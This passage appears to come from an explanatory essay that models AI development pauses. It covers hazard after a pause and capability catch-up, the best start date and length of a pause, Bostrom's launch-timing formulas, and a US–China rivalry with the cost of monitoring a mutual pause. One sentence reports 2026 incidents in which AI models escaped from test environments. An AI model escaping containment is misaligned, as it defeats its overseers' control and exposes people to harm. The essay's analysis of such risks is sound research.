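If step hazard is proportional to speed, so that moving faster does not make any single step more dangerous, the lab accumulates a hazard of 0.018 during the pause, then 0.297 of state hazard and 0.416 of step hazard. The total is 0.731, which gives a 52 percent probability of catastrophe (again a new calculation from Gan's equations), compared with 40 percent if the lab had resumed at the old pace. Catch-up therefore removes about a third of the pause's 35-point reduction in risk, even though it shortens the lab's exposure to dangerous models.

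In this model, whether the overhang raises or lowers total risk depends on how much labs learn from safety research. If they learn nothing, faster development lowers risk by reducing exposure. If the research works as well as the scenario assumes, faster development raises risk, because a lab skips months in which it would have made its later models safer, and losing that work adds more risk than the reduced exposure removes.

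Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example of the same problem. They multiply a danger that grows with technology by a safety factor that improves only with calendar time. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. Their conclusion that acceleration reduces risk applies when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. New chips after a pause would certainly speed up capability research, but they would speed up safety research only if it can use them.

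Faster development after a pause can't raise total risk in Gan's main model, because only safety's share of compute matters. In his version where the amount of compute also matters, a one-year pause that moves research's share of compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 68 percentage points, compared with 55 in the main scenario. Some of that difference comes from faster learning during the pause, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what happens afterwards.

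The next table combines the two effects for a one-year pause at the start. Without the pause, the probability is 75 percent throughout.

| Exponent b | Probability of catastrophe with no safety learning | Probability with safety research at its usual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gan's assumption) | 70 percent | 52 percent |
| 1.5 | 74 percent | 55 percent |
| 2 | 78 percent | 59 percent |
| 3 | 85 percent | 68 percent |

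With learning, the pause breaks even at an exponent of about 3.7, which would mean that doubling the speed of development made each step more than six times as dangerous. That seems unlikely but not absurd for a lab that is already struggling to check its own work. The fitted yield is only a guess, and at half that yield, still with 75 percent at full speed, the pause breaks even at an exponent of about 2.75.

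Gan comes closest to measuring how much risk speed adds when he compares two endings for a pause in which safety research also takes over the research share. If the lab then returns half of its compute to capability research, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. If it resumes by a replay, which holds development to the original pace, the probability is 15 percent. The first pause begins in month 1.5 and the second at the start of takeoff. The same equations still give 20 percent when the first pause is moved to the start, so nearly all of the difference comes from the pace.

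The five-point gap is smaller than the 12-point gap between 40 and 52 percent because so much safety research during the pause has already removed most of the danger that speed could affect. The gap would widen if haste itself were dangerous. The full-share ending leaves a risk of 24 percent at b = 2 and 30 percent at b = 3, while the replay stays at 15 percent because its pace is unchanged.

### Does haste make each step more dangerous?

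Gan's exponent of 1 implies that a lab is equally likely to make a disastrous mistake when training a new model whether it has had two months or three to study the previous one, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

Suppose a lab takes a fixed number of weeks to notice a flaw in a model, and the danger is proportional to how much further development it has built on that model by then. A lab moving twice as fast will have built twice as much when it notices, so each development step is twice as dangerous. It also takes twice as many steps a month, so its monthly hazard is four times as high. The hazard therefore grows with the square of the lab's speed (b = 2), which is enough for a pause followed by faster development to raise total risk if the pause brings no safety learning.

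Reviewers can also fall behind. Suppose a lab's staff can check a fixed amount of new work each month, only unchecked work is dangerous, and at full speed they check half of it. If development goes 1.4 times as fast, the unchecked part grows from 0.5 to 0.9 units a month, which makes each unit of progress about 1.3 times as dangerous. In the one-year pause without learning, the added step hazard after the restart cancels the state hazard saved by going faster, and the 0.028 from waiting makes the pause slightly harmful. The pause would leave total risk unchanged if staff could check 46 percent of the work at full speed. Going faster would add little danger per unit of progress at a lab that checked almost nothing to begin with, and more at a careful lab.

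Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments before April 2026 shows that this danger is realistic. But we can't estimate the exponent from it without comparing the share of faulty environments with the share when Anthropic was producing them more slowly, and estimating how much the faults mattered.

In his post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is for two years of progress to be spread over two years than to come all at once at the end. He thinks smoother progress would help governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare. He also thinks time is most useful shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. A pause followed by a burst adds a year early on but removes some time later. These are arguments rather than measurements, and some of them concern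 lost learning, which would be a problem even if b were 1.

A common counterargument is that a slow pace leaves the world exposed for longer to systems that nobody fully understands. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which summarizes earlier work by Aschenbrenner, describes a version of this for economic growth: faster growth may increase the danger each year, but a society that becomes rich sooner can also afford to turn to safety sooner, and so faces fewer dangerous years. The exposure argument is valid, but Gan's state hazard already includes it, so using it as a reason for a low exponent would count it twice.

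A better reason for a low exponent is that some safety measures cost the same however much they cover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which gives early warning however many laboratories are running risky experiments. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory. AI development has both kinds of safety measure. One good monitor can watch many training runs, but if a company buys more chips and trains its models on more tasks, it needs more people to read through those tasks.

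They also show that governments might respond to faster progress with stricter rules. In their model, if a government is already limiting risk and chooses its policy optimally, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as the exponent is below

1 + β/(γ − 1),

where β measures how strongly danger falls when society gives up consumption for safety, and γ, here above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With β = 1.5 and γ = 2, for example, the limit is 2.5 instead of 1. They warn that the model exaggerates how far safety efforts can cover several dangers at once, and that poor policy could reduce or reverse the effect. The months after a pause would be a bad time to rely on it. In Gan's scenario the lab crosses the upper half of the capability range in about two months, and few governments could write and enforce new rules that quickly.

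Who does the checking may matter most. At the restart, the lab has four times the compute but develops only twice as fast. If AI systems do most of the checking, and their capacity grows in proportion to compute, the lab could check each step twice as thoroughly as before, and the exponent might even be below 1. If the checking depends on people, or if the lab uses the new chips for capability research without expanding its monitoring, the exponent is probably well above 1. AI checkers would help only if the lab had good reason to trust them, and after a pause they would have to judge models more capable than any they had checked before.

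## When should a pause begin, and how long should it last?

A government that could pause frontier development for only about a year would have to choose when to do it. If it pauses early, the models already in use are fairly harmless, and what researchers learn helps protect against every later model. If it waits, researchers have more capable models to study and perhaps better AI assistants to help them. But by then the world has already faced some of the risk, and the pause itself is more dangerous because the models in use can do more harm.

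Gan compares possible dates with capability catch-up again set aside, so any difference between them comes from when the safety research takes place.

### The falling value of a month

A month's pause lowers total risk if mA > w, where m is the safety knowledge gained, A the hazard still ahead and w the monthly hazard of standing still. Call the difference v = mA − w. As development proceeds, A shrinks because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and w grows because the current model is more dangerous. If the safety yield σ is constant and safety research always gets its usual share of compute, v changes at the rate

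dv/dt = −[h′(F) + σk(F)] × (dF/dt) × e^(−S).

Here h′(F) is how steeply state hazard rises with capability, and σk(F) is the step hazard that a month of research would have removed if the lab had not already passed it. (The state hazard already passed cancels out because the lab also learns about safety while developing AI, which lowers w by the same amount.) As long as state hazard rises with capability, v can only fall.

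In Gan's 18-month scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 if safety research keeps its usual share of compute. A pause that begins after month 15.9 raises hazard instead. If safety research also takes over the research compute, the initial one-month pause lowers hazard by 0.255 and the cutoff moves to month 16.7. If all compute serves customers, the cutoff is month 14.8. Safety learning is more than four times as fast in the fastest case as in the slowest, but the cutoff shifts by less than two months because the hazard of staying paused more than triples between months 15 and 17.

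The next table applies his formula to a 12-month pause at different dates. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Start of pause | Hazard ahead | Monthly hazard of standing still | Probability, all compute to customers | Probability, usual safety share | Probability, research compute to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 57 percent | 40 percent | 15 percent |
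| Month 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 59 percent | 43 percent | 19 percent |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 65 percent | 52 percent | 31 percent |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 76 percent | 67 percent | 50 percent |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 94 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |

Delaying the pause by six months loses little of its benefit, but delaying it by fifteen months loses most of it. The last useful start date is still later than month 12.8, which is the limit for a lab that learns nothing from its pause and then catches up.

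### Better research later, and knowledge that fades

A constant yield favors early pauses by construction. Gan therefore lets the yield rise with capability, and lets old knowledge lose value as new models replace the ones it came from:

dS/dt = σ(F)y(s) − d × (dF/dt) × S.

The constant d sets how quickly knowledge fades. Knowledge fades only when capability advances, so none is lost during the pause. With d = ln 2, half of the knowledge a lab has at the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end.

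To compare an early start t₁ with a later start t₂, let z₁(u) and z₂(u) be the extra knowledge from each pause that still applies when the lab reaches the point it would have reached in month u without a pause. Let E₁ and E₂ be the hazard accumulated during each pause, and T the end of the takeoff period. The later start gives the lower total hazard if and only if

∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u)[e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u)[1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁.

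The left side is the extra protection the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection the lab gives up between t₁ and t₂, plus the extra danger of pausing with a more capable model. If the yield is constant and knowledge never fades, both pauses produce equally useful knowledge, so the left side is zero and waiting can't help.

Gan works through four cases. In each, the pause lasts 12 months, the research compute goes to safety research, and the probability without a pause is 75 percent.

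| Yield at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives the whole takeoff | Best start | Probability if the pause starts at once | Probability at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

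Only the combination makes much difference. Fading alone moves the best time to start a pause by two months, and waiting gains just 0.03 percentage points.

A comparison of starts at month 0 and month 9.2 shows why. By month 9.2 the lab has climbed only 18 percent of the capability index, so a yield that eventually triples is just 22 percent higher. Knowledge gained then also goes through less development afterward, so 14 percent more of it remains at any later point. Together these give 39 percent more useful knowledge. The next table shows both sides of Gan's inequality for this wait. The calculation is new and keeps the full-speed hazard the same in all four cases, whereas Gan rescales his hazard functions slightly differently.

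| Assumption | Extra protection after month 9.2 | Protection given up earlier, plus extra exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yield, no fading | 0 | 0.110 |
| Yield triples | 0.055 | 0.103 |
| Half of knowledge fades | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| Both | 0.135 | 0.102 |

If knowledge lasts, a one-year pause at the start removes 89 percent of later hazard, so a more productive year can remove little more. If half of the knowledge fades, the early pause leaves about a third of the hazard from the final models. Better research can then remove more, so the two effects together are worth more than their sum.

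With a 36-month takeoff, the best time to start a pause stays at month 0 if knowledge lasts. It moves to month 21.3 if knowledge fades, and to month 26.1 with both effects. In that last case, waiting until then lowers the probability from 31 to 25 percent.

Even in the case most favorable to waiting, a pause that comes too early does much less harm than one that comes too late. In the 18-month scenario, starting at once instead of in month 9.2 raises the probability of catastrophe by three percentage points. Starting in month 13.5 leaves that probability at 32 percent, and starting in month 15 leaves it at about 42 percent. A regulator would also have trouble telling these dates apart, because capability is rising very fast by then. A government that isn't sure where it stands in a takeoff should therefore probably lean toward an earlier pause, if Gan is roughly right about how steeply the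 danger rises.

Nobody has measured whether the yield rises with capability. Amodei thinks researchers learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, which supports a rising yield. Gan calls Amodei's view a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

### The best length

Gan also proves that if the start date is fixed and development runs at full speed before and after the pause, either no pause or the longest pause allowed gives a total hazard at least as low as any length in between.

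If safety knowledge doesn't fade as models advance, then whenever the first month of a pause is worth taking, so is every later month. If it does fade, new knowledge applies fully to the current model but only partly to later ones, so a pause reduces the risk of staying at the current model faster than the risk of moving on. The case for another month therefore gets stronger as the pause goes on. A short pause late in the takeoff can even raise total risk when a longer one would lower it.

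The first months of a pause still remove more hazard than the last. If safety research takes over the research compute at the start of takeoff, his formula gives a 55 percent probability of catastrophe after a three-month pause, 37 percent after six months, 15 percent after a year and 3 percent after two years. The twelfth month removes about an eighth as much hazard as the first.

The result applies only when cumulative hazard is all that matters. It leaves out the value of services customers lose, and it doesn't cover a lab that can choose its pace after the pause. A limit on monthly hazard can also rule out some start dates or lengths for the pause.

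Gan also assumes that researchers keep learning at the same rate for as long as capability stands still. Suppose instead that the yield halves with every six months of pause and that knowledge does not fade. The best length is then finite. For a pause that starts with the takeoff and gives safety the research compute, it is about 41 months, and for one that starts in month 15 it is between 11 and 12 months. After that, each further month adds more danger than it removes. (These are new calculations from Gan's condition mA > w.)

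### Counting people who die while they wait

A pause should also be finite if the harm from delay grows every month. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as this kind of harm. He asks when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to maximize the expected remaining life of people alive today.

In his basic model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The launch kills everyone with probability p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), which falls at rate r as safety improves. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

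E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. In the second, e^(−m₀t) is the fraction of today's population still alive at the launch, 1 − p(t) is the chance that it goes well, and 1/m₁ is life expectancy afterward. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

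Suppose the risk of launching today is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so that r ≈ 0.105. With the same life expectancies as before (m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400), the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then, the launch risk has fallen to the 19 percent threshold found earlier, but 21 percent of today's population has died. Expected life per person is about 910 years with the wait, compared with 700 years for an immediate launch.

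Bostrom tabulates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5 percent | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent | Initial risk 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
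| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

He also varies what people want. In the 9.4-year case, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the best delay to 11.3 years. Adding the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now shortens it to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4. These effects are modest, but they are much larger when safety improves slowly. With an initial risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the same three steps move the best delay from 14.3 years to 75.8, then to 27.1, and then to 31.7.

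The best delay depends on the 1,400-year life expectancy more than is apparent from the table. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give a best delay of about 19 years in the 50 percent case, instead of 9.4.

Bostrom points out that people of different ages would also choose different dates. In the 50 percent case, someone who expects to live another 10 years would wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 years would wait almost 13 years. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or sick, would favor an earlier launch.

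### Pausing once advanced AI exists

Bostrom's basic model assumes that anyone could launch at any time and that safety improves steadily. His multiphase model drops both assumptions and gives the best-developed argument for a late pause. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) they could deploy. In Phase 2 they hold it back. Researchers can then study the system and get its help, so he expects a burst of safety progress that soon fades.

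In his scenarios, Bostrom assumes that safety work in Phase 1 lowers the launch risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. In Phase 2, once the AGI exists, he assumes the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, then by 25 percent a year for one year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year from then on. At these rates, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 remove 48 percent of the risk, while 1.3 years of Phase 1 at 5 percent a year remove about 6 percent.

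The next table gives his best pause after AGI becomes available, for the scenarios that use 5 percent in Phase 1.

| Risk of launching today | AGI available now | AGI available in 5 years | AGI available in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 20 percent | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50 percent | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80 percent | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
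| 95 percent | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

Several entries repeat because safety progress slows abruptly after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and these are natural moments to stop waiting.

If the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1, it is often better to hurry through it. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI five years away and a 50 percent risk, the best plan is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. With an 80 percent risk, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

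The length of a pause could also depend on test results. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers test the AGI each time safety work has cut the danger by another 20 percent. Bostrom assumes these tests can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Still, dangerous systems fail more often, so a run of passes justifies an earlier launch and repeated failures justify a longer wait. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, with AGI available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

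Bostrom's preference for a late pause seems to contradict Gan's for an early one. They differ mainly because in Bostrom's model an AGI is dangerous only when someone launches it. Developers can hold it for a year, and the only harm from the delay is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. In Gan's scenario, the lab's current model can cause a catastrophe at any time, and the last models before the end of takeoff carry a state hazard of about 0.6 a month.

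Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, for example through new bioweapons or war. He doubles the death rate, which adds 0.025 a year. This is about the hazard of Gan's first model (0.028 a year), while the hazard of Gan's last model is nearly 300 times higher. Even this increase shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6 if AGI is available now and the initial risk is 80 percent. The safety of a late pause therefore depends heavily on whether developers can contain a model that they have built but not released. The 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's models escaped from test environments, are a reason to doubt that they can.

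The other difference is the pace of safety research. At Gan's fitted yield, safety research removes 64 percent of later hazard in a year. Gan assumes this rate for the whole takeoff, while Bostrom expects a similar rate for only about four months after AGI arrives. Bostrom's Phase 1 rates correspond to a twentieth to a tenth of Gan's yield, and at yields that low, an early pause achieves little in Gan's model too.

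Gan and Bostrom also mean different things by "early". Gan's takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering, which may already be close to Bostrom's Phase 2. Gan's results don't support a pause long before that point.

### Growth and future generations

Delay also sacrifices economic growth. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones weighs this loss against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. How long the planner should run it depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

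Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and the planner cares only about welfare after the AI stops. If a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, running the AI for another year is worthwhile until that ratio reaches ten (10 percent divided by 1 percent). If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with the square of consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4 percent. Jones also finds that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers ordinary mortality, and Bostrom's results also depend on this benefit.

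The main objection to Bostrom's approach is that it ignores people not yet born. In the 50 percent case, with the earlier example's background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years instead of 9.4. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes this wider view, but Binder was still surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

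Bostrom acknowledges the omission, saying he had planned to analyze timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk but put this off for later work that "might never get done". Under his post, one commenter defends a focus on existing people as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence over a decision. The commenter grants that people want their children to have happy lives, which favors waiting, but adds that they may want the same for their parents, which favors haste. Others point out that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that the policy is right.

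Readers also disagree about what Bostrom's paper recommends. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as arguing for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, concludes from it that a pause might make sense at the very end of development but would be risky. Bostrom's multiphase results support parts of both readings. Many of his scenarios favor hurrying toward AGI, but most also favor a pause before anyone deploys it, and the case for hurrying weakens when the initial risk is high.

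### How timing can make a pause backfire

The paper ends with a long list of ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several depend on timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. None of Gan's formulas includes this risk, though it weakens the case for acting early when in doubt. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. A longer pause also exposes the world for longer to existing AI and to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

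A pause may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. In his scenario, the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so each group may prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group with the same preference has taken over. He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, but is more concerned about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

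Other dangers on his list have less to do with timing. Development might move to less cooperative countries, secret programs or the military. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without reducing risk, and enforcement might require dangerous powers of surveillance and control. A pause could also cause a recession, lead countries to accuse each other of cheating, radicalize some of its supporters or unite the industry against safety researchers. Bostrom finds many of these outcomes plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, so they can't simply be subtracted from the benefits in the tables above.

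## What changes if a rival keeps developing?

The models so far describe a single developer or an industry that stops all at once. A rival country that keeps developing AI limits how long a pause can last, because few governments would let a competitor overtake their own companies. It is also a second source of danger, since a catastrophe that begins in the rival's labs would harm everyone.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival to his takeoff model. One country leads, and a follower starts six months behind and develops at full speed whatever the leader does. Like his other papers, this one has not been peer reviewed and uses judgments as inputs.

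### Catching a halted leader

The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B).

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, just as the leader's does. The second term, diffusion, is the knowledge that spreads from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the capability gap each month, so its effect is large when the gap is wide and shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

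Suppose the follower is six units of capability behind and advances one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If diffusion stayed at 0.8 after the leader halted, the follower would catch up in six months. But once it has closed half of the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4, and near the end it supplies almost nothing. With constant own research, the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ,

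where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Here u = 0.8/0.2 = 4 and δ = 0.8/6 ≈ 0.133, so T* ≈ 12.1 months, twice the original lag. In Gan's full calibration, where own research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and the follower needs 12 months.

Gan inferred the 81 percent figure rather than measuring it. The calculation takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solves for the level of diffusion that would reconcile them. In the simpler formula, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply that diffusion supplies 94 percent of progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent.

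A follower that relies on its own research is much harder to hold off. With as much compute as the leader and no diffusion at all, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. (It takes less than six because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground.)

A leader that slows down instead of halting keeps its lead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader can match that pace by using 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research instead of the usual 50 percent. But it would stay barely ahead and have almost no time to react if anything went wrong.

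### How far behind are Chinese laboratories?

The obvious example of Gan's leader and follower is the United States and China. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk compiled estimates of how far Chinese labs trail American ones and how much they depend on American models. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about seven months, based on public releases. ChinaTalk's author adds two months, because US companies often hold back their best models while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

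The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk suspects they recover somewhat more, because followers also buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. It calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream.

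These figures provide a check on Gan's calibration. Under his assumption that research speed scales with the square root of compute, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would work at a quarter of the leader's speed, but his follower works at only 13 percent. In his case closest to a quarter, 27 percent, a follower six months behind catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12. But China may be more than six months behind. For a follower at a quarter of the leader's speed and seven to nine months behind, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about 11 to 13.5 months. The effects of the faster speed and the longer lag therefore roughly cancel, and 12 months looks reasonable as a guess about China in late 2026.

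Some observers see a smaller gap. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 were within a few percent of the leading US models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a few percent on a benchmark can represent months of work. In July, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said the US had seemed to be pulling further ahead until the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Jie Tang, cofounder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, predicting that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of 2026.

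How much a rival drafts off the leading labs could also change. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Labs can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the tools it uses, which is what a rival needs to train coding agents.

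In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to only 13.5. ChinaTalk points out that US labs might get a similar effect by releasing models later. If learning from US models saves Chinese labs six months, and US labs held each model back for an extra six, Chinese labs would lose about six months of access to new models and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on US compute or automated research to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. A full halt is a harder case, because US labs would stop advancing while Chinese labs continued their own research.

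### Global risk when only one country slows down

The follower's models are as dangerous as the leader's at the same capability, but its safety research is half as productive. Gan counts no danger from the follower until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In his main version, the danger from both countries ends when either one completes its takeoff, for example because the winner stops the other's program. In the alternative version, each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff.

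| Leader's policy, with the follower racing | Global probability of catastrophe | Starting in the leader's labs | Starting in the follower's labs | Global probability if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 percent | 67 | 13 | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause, research compute to safety | 29 percent | 19 | 10 | 94 percent |
| 5 percent of compute to research and 25 to safety throughout | 41 percent | 11 | 31 | 86 percent |
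| Extra safety research paid for by customers' compute | 57 percent | 41 | 16 | 99 percent |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97 percent | 49 | 47 | 99 percent |
| Research only with older models | 87 percent | 51 | 36 | 97 percent |

The early pause works well because the follower doesn't reach the milestone where it becomes dangerous until the pause is nearly over. The follower catches up with the leader just as the pause ends, so the leader can't safely wait any longer.

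With a rival racing, the last two rules raise the global probability of catastrophe, even though they lower it on the leader's own frontier. A ceiling on monthly risk slows development just enough to keep the hazard under a limit, and moves the freed compute to safety research. It lowers the probability on the leader's frontier from 75 to 65 percent. Making researchers work with older models lowers it to 68 percent. Both rules would therefore look sensible to a government that considered only its own labs.

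Policies that slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, keep it near the top of the capability range for extra months while the follower catches up through diffusion. There are then two very dangerous frontiers at once, one with much weaker safety research, and both countries take longer to finish. Fixed shares for research and safety spread the delay over the whole takeoff, including the months when the follower is still fairly harmless. Even so, too much delay shifts the danger abroad. If the leader cuts its research share to 0.85 percent, its takeoff lasts 47 months and the global risk rises to 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower.

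The reversal depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. If both takeoffs run to completion, the ceiling leaves the probability at 99 percent and the older-model rule lowers it to 97. With risks this high, restraining the leader can do little harm or good. The follower's knowledge of safety then matters more. If its safety research were as productive as the leader's, a 12-month pause by the leader would leave a global probability of 62 percent instead of 94. If the follower kept its weaker program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47 percent. A government that paused alone would therefore have a selfish reason to share its safety findings with its rival.

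### When both countries pause

A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the global probability to 27 percent in Gan's main version, barely better than the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. Its advantage is that it can last longer without either country losing ground. The probability falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. (If both takeoffs run to completion, a 24-month pause still leaves 79 percent.)

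Each country would gain from the pause, but each could gain more by advancing secretly while the other waited. An agreement therefore needs inspections that would detect a secret restart early enough for the other country to respond. The leader's time to respond is the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's own program.

The follower's catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Research capacity doubles every year, so after 24 months the follower's own research would start at four times its original speed. Diffusion would be no faster than before, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters, from 12 months to 5.74.

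Gan then asks whether both countries would still pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. He assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over advanced AI is worth a total of 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out alone. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Assumed probability of catastrophe | Payoff before monitoring |
|---|---|---|
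| Both pause | 10 percent | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 20 percent | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40 percent | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20 percent | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Suppose inspectors would discover a secret program at a rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The cheater gets away with it with probability e^(−mw), and otherwise ends up in a race. Cheating doesn't pay if

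e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383. The shorter the response time, the more monitoring a country needs. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m can't exceed 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056. Together the two limits mean that the response time must be at least 0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

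| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. This point comes well before the end of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which proposes that the US and China halt at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.

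At the start of the pause, the monitoring required for this kind of deterrence would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile at Gan's payoffs, but a government might want more certainty. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

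### What moves the deadline

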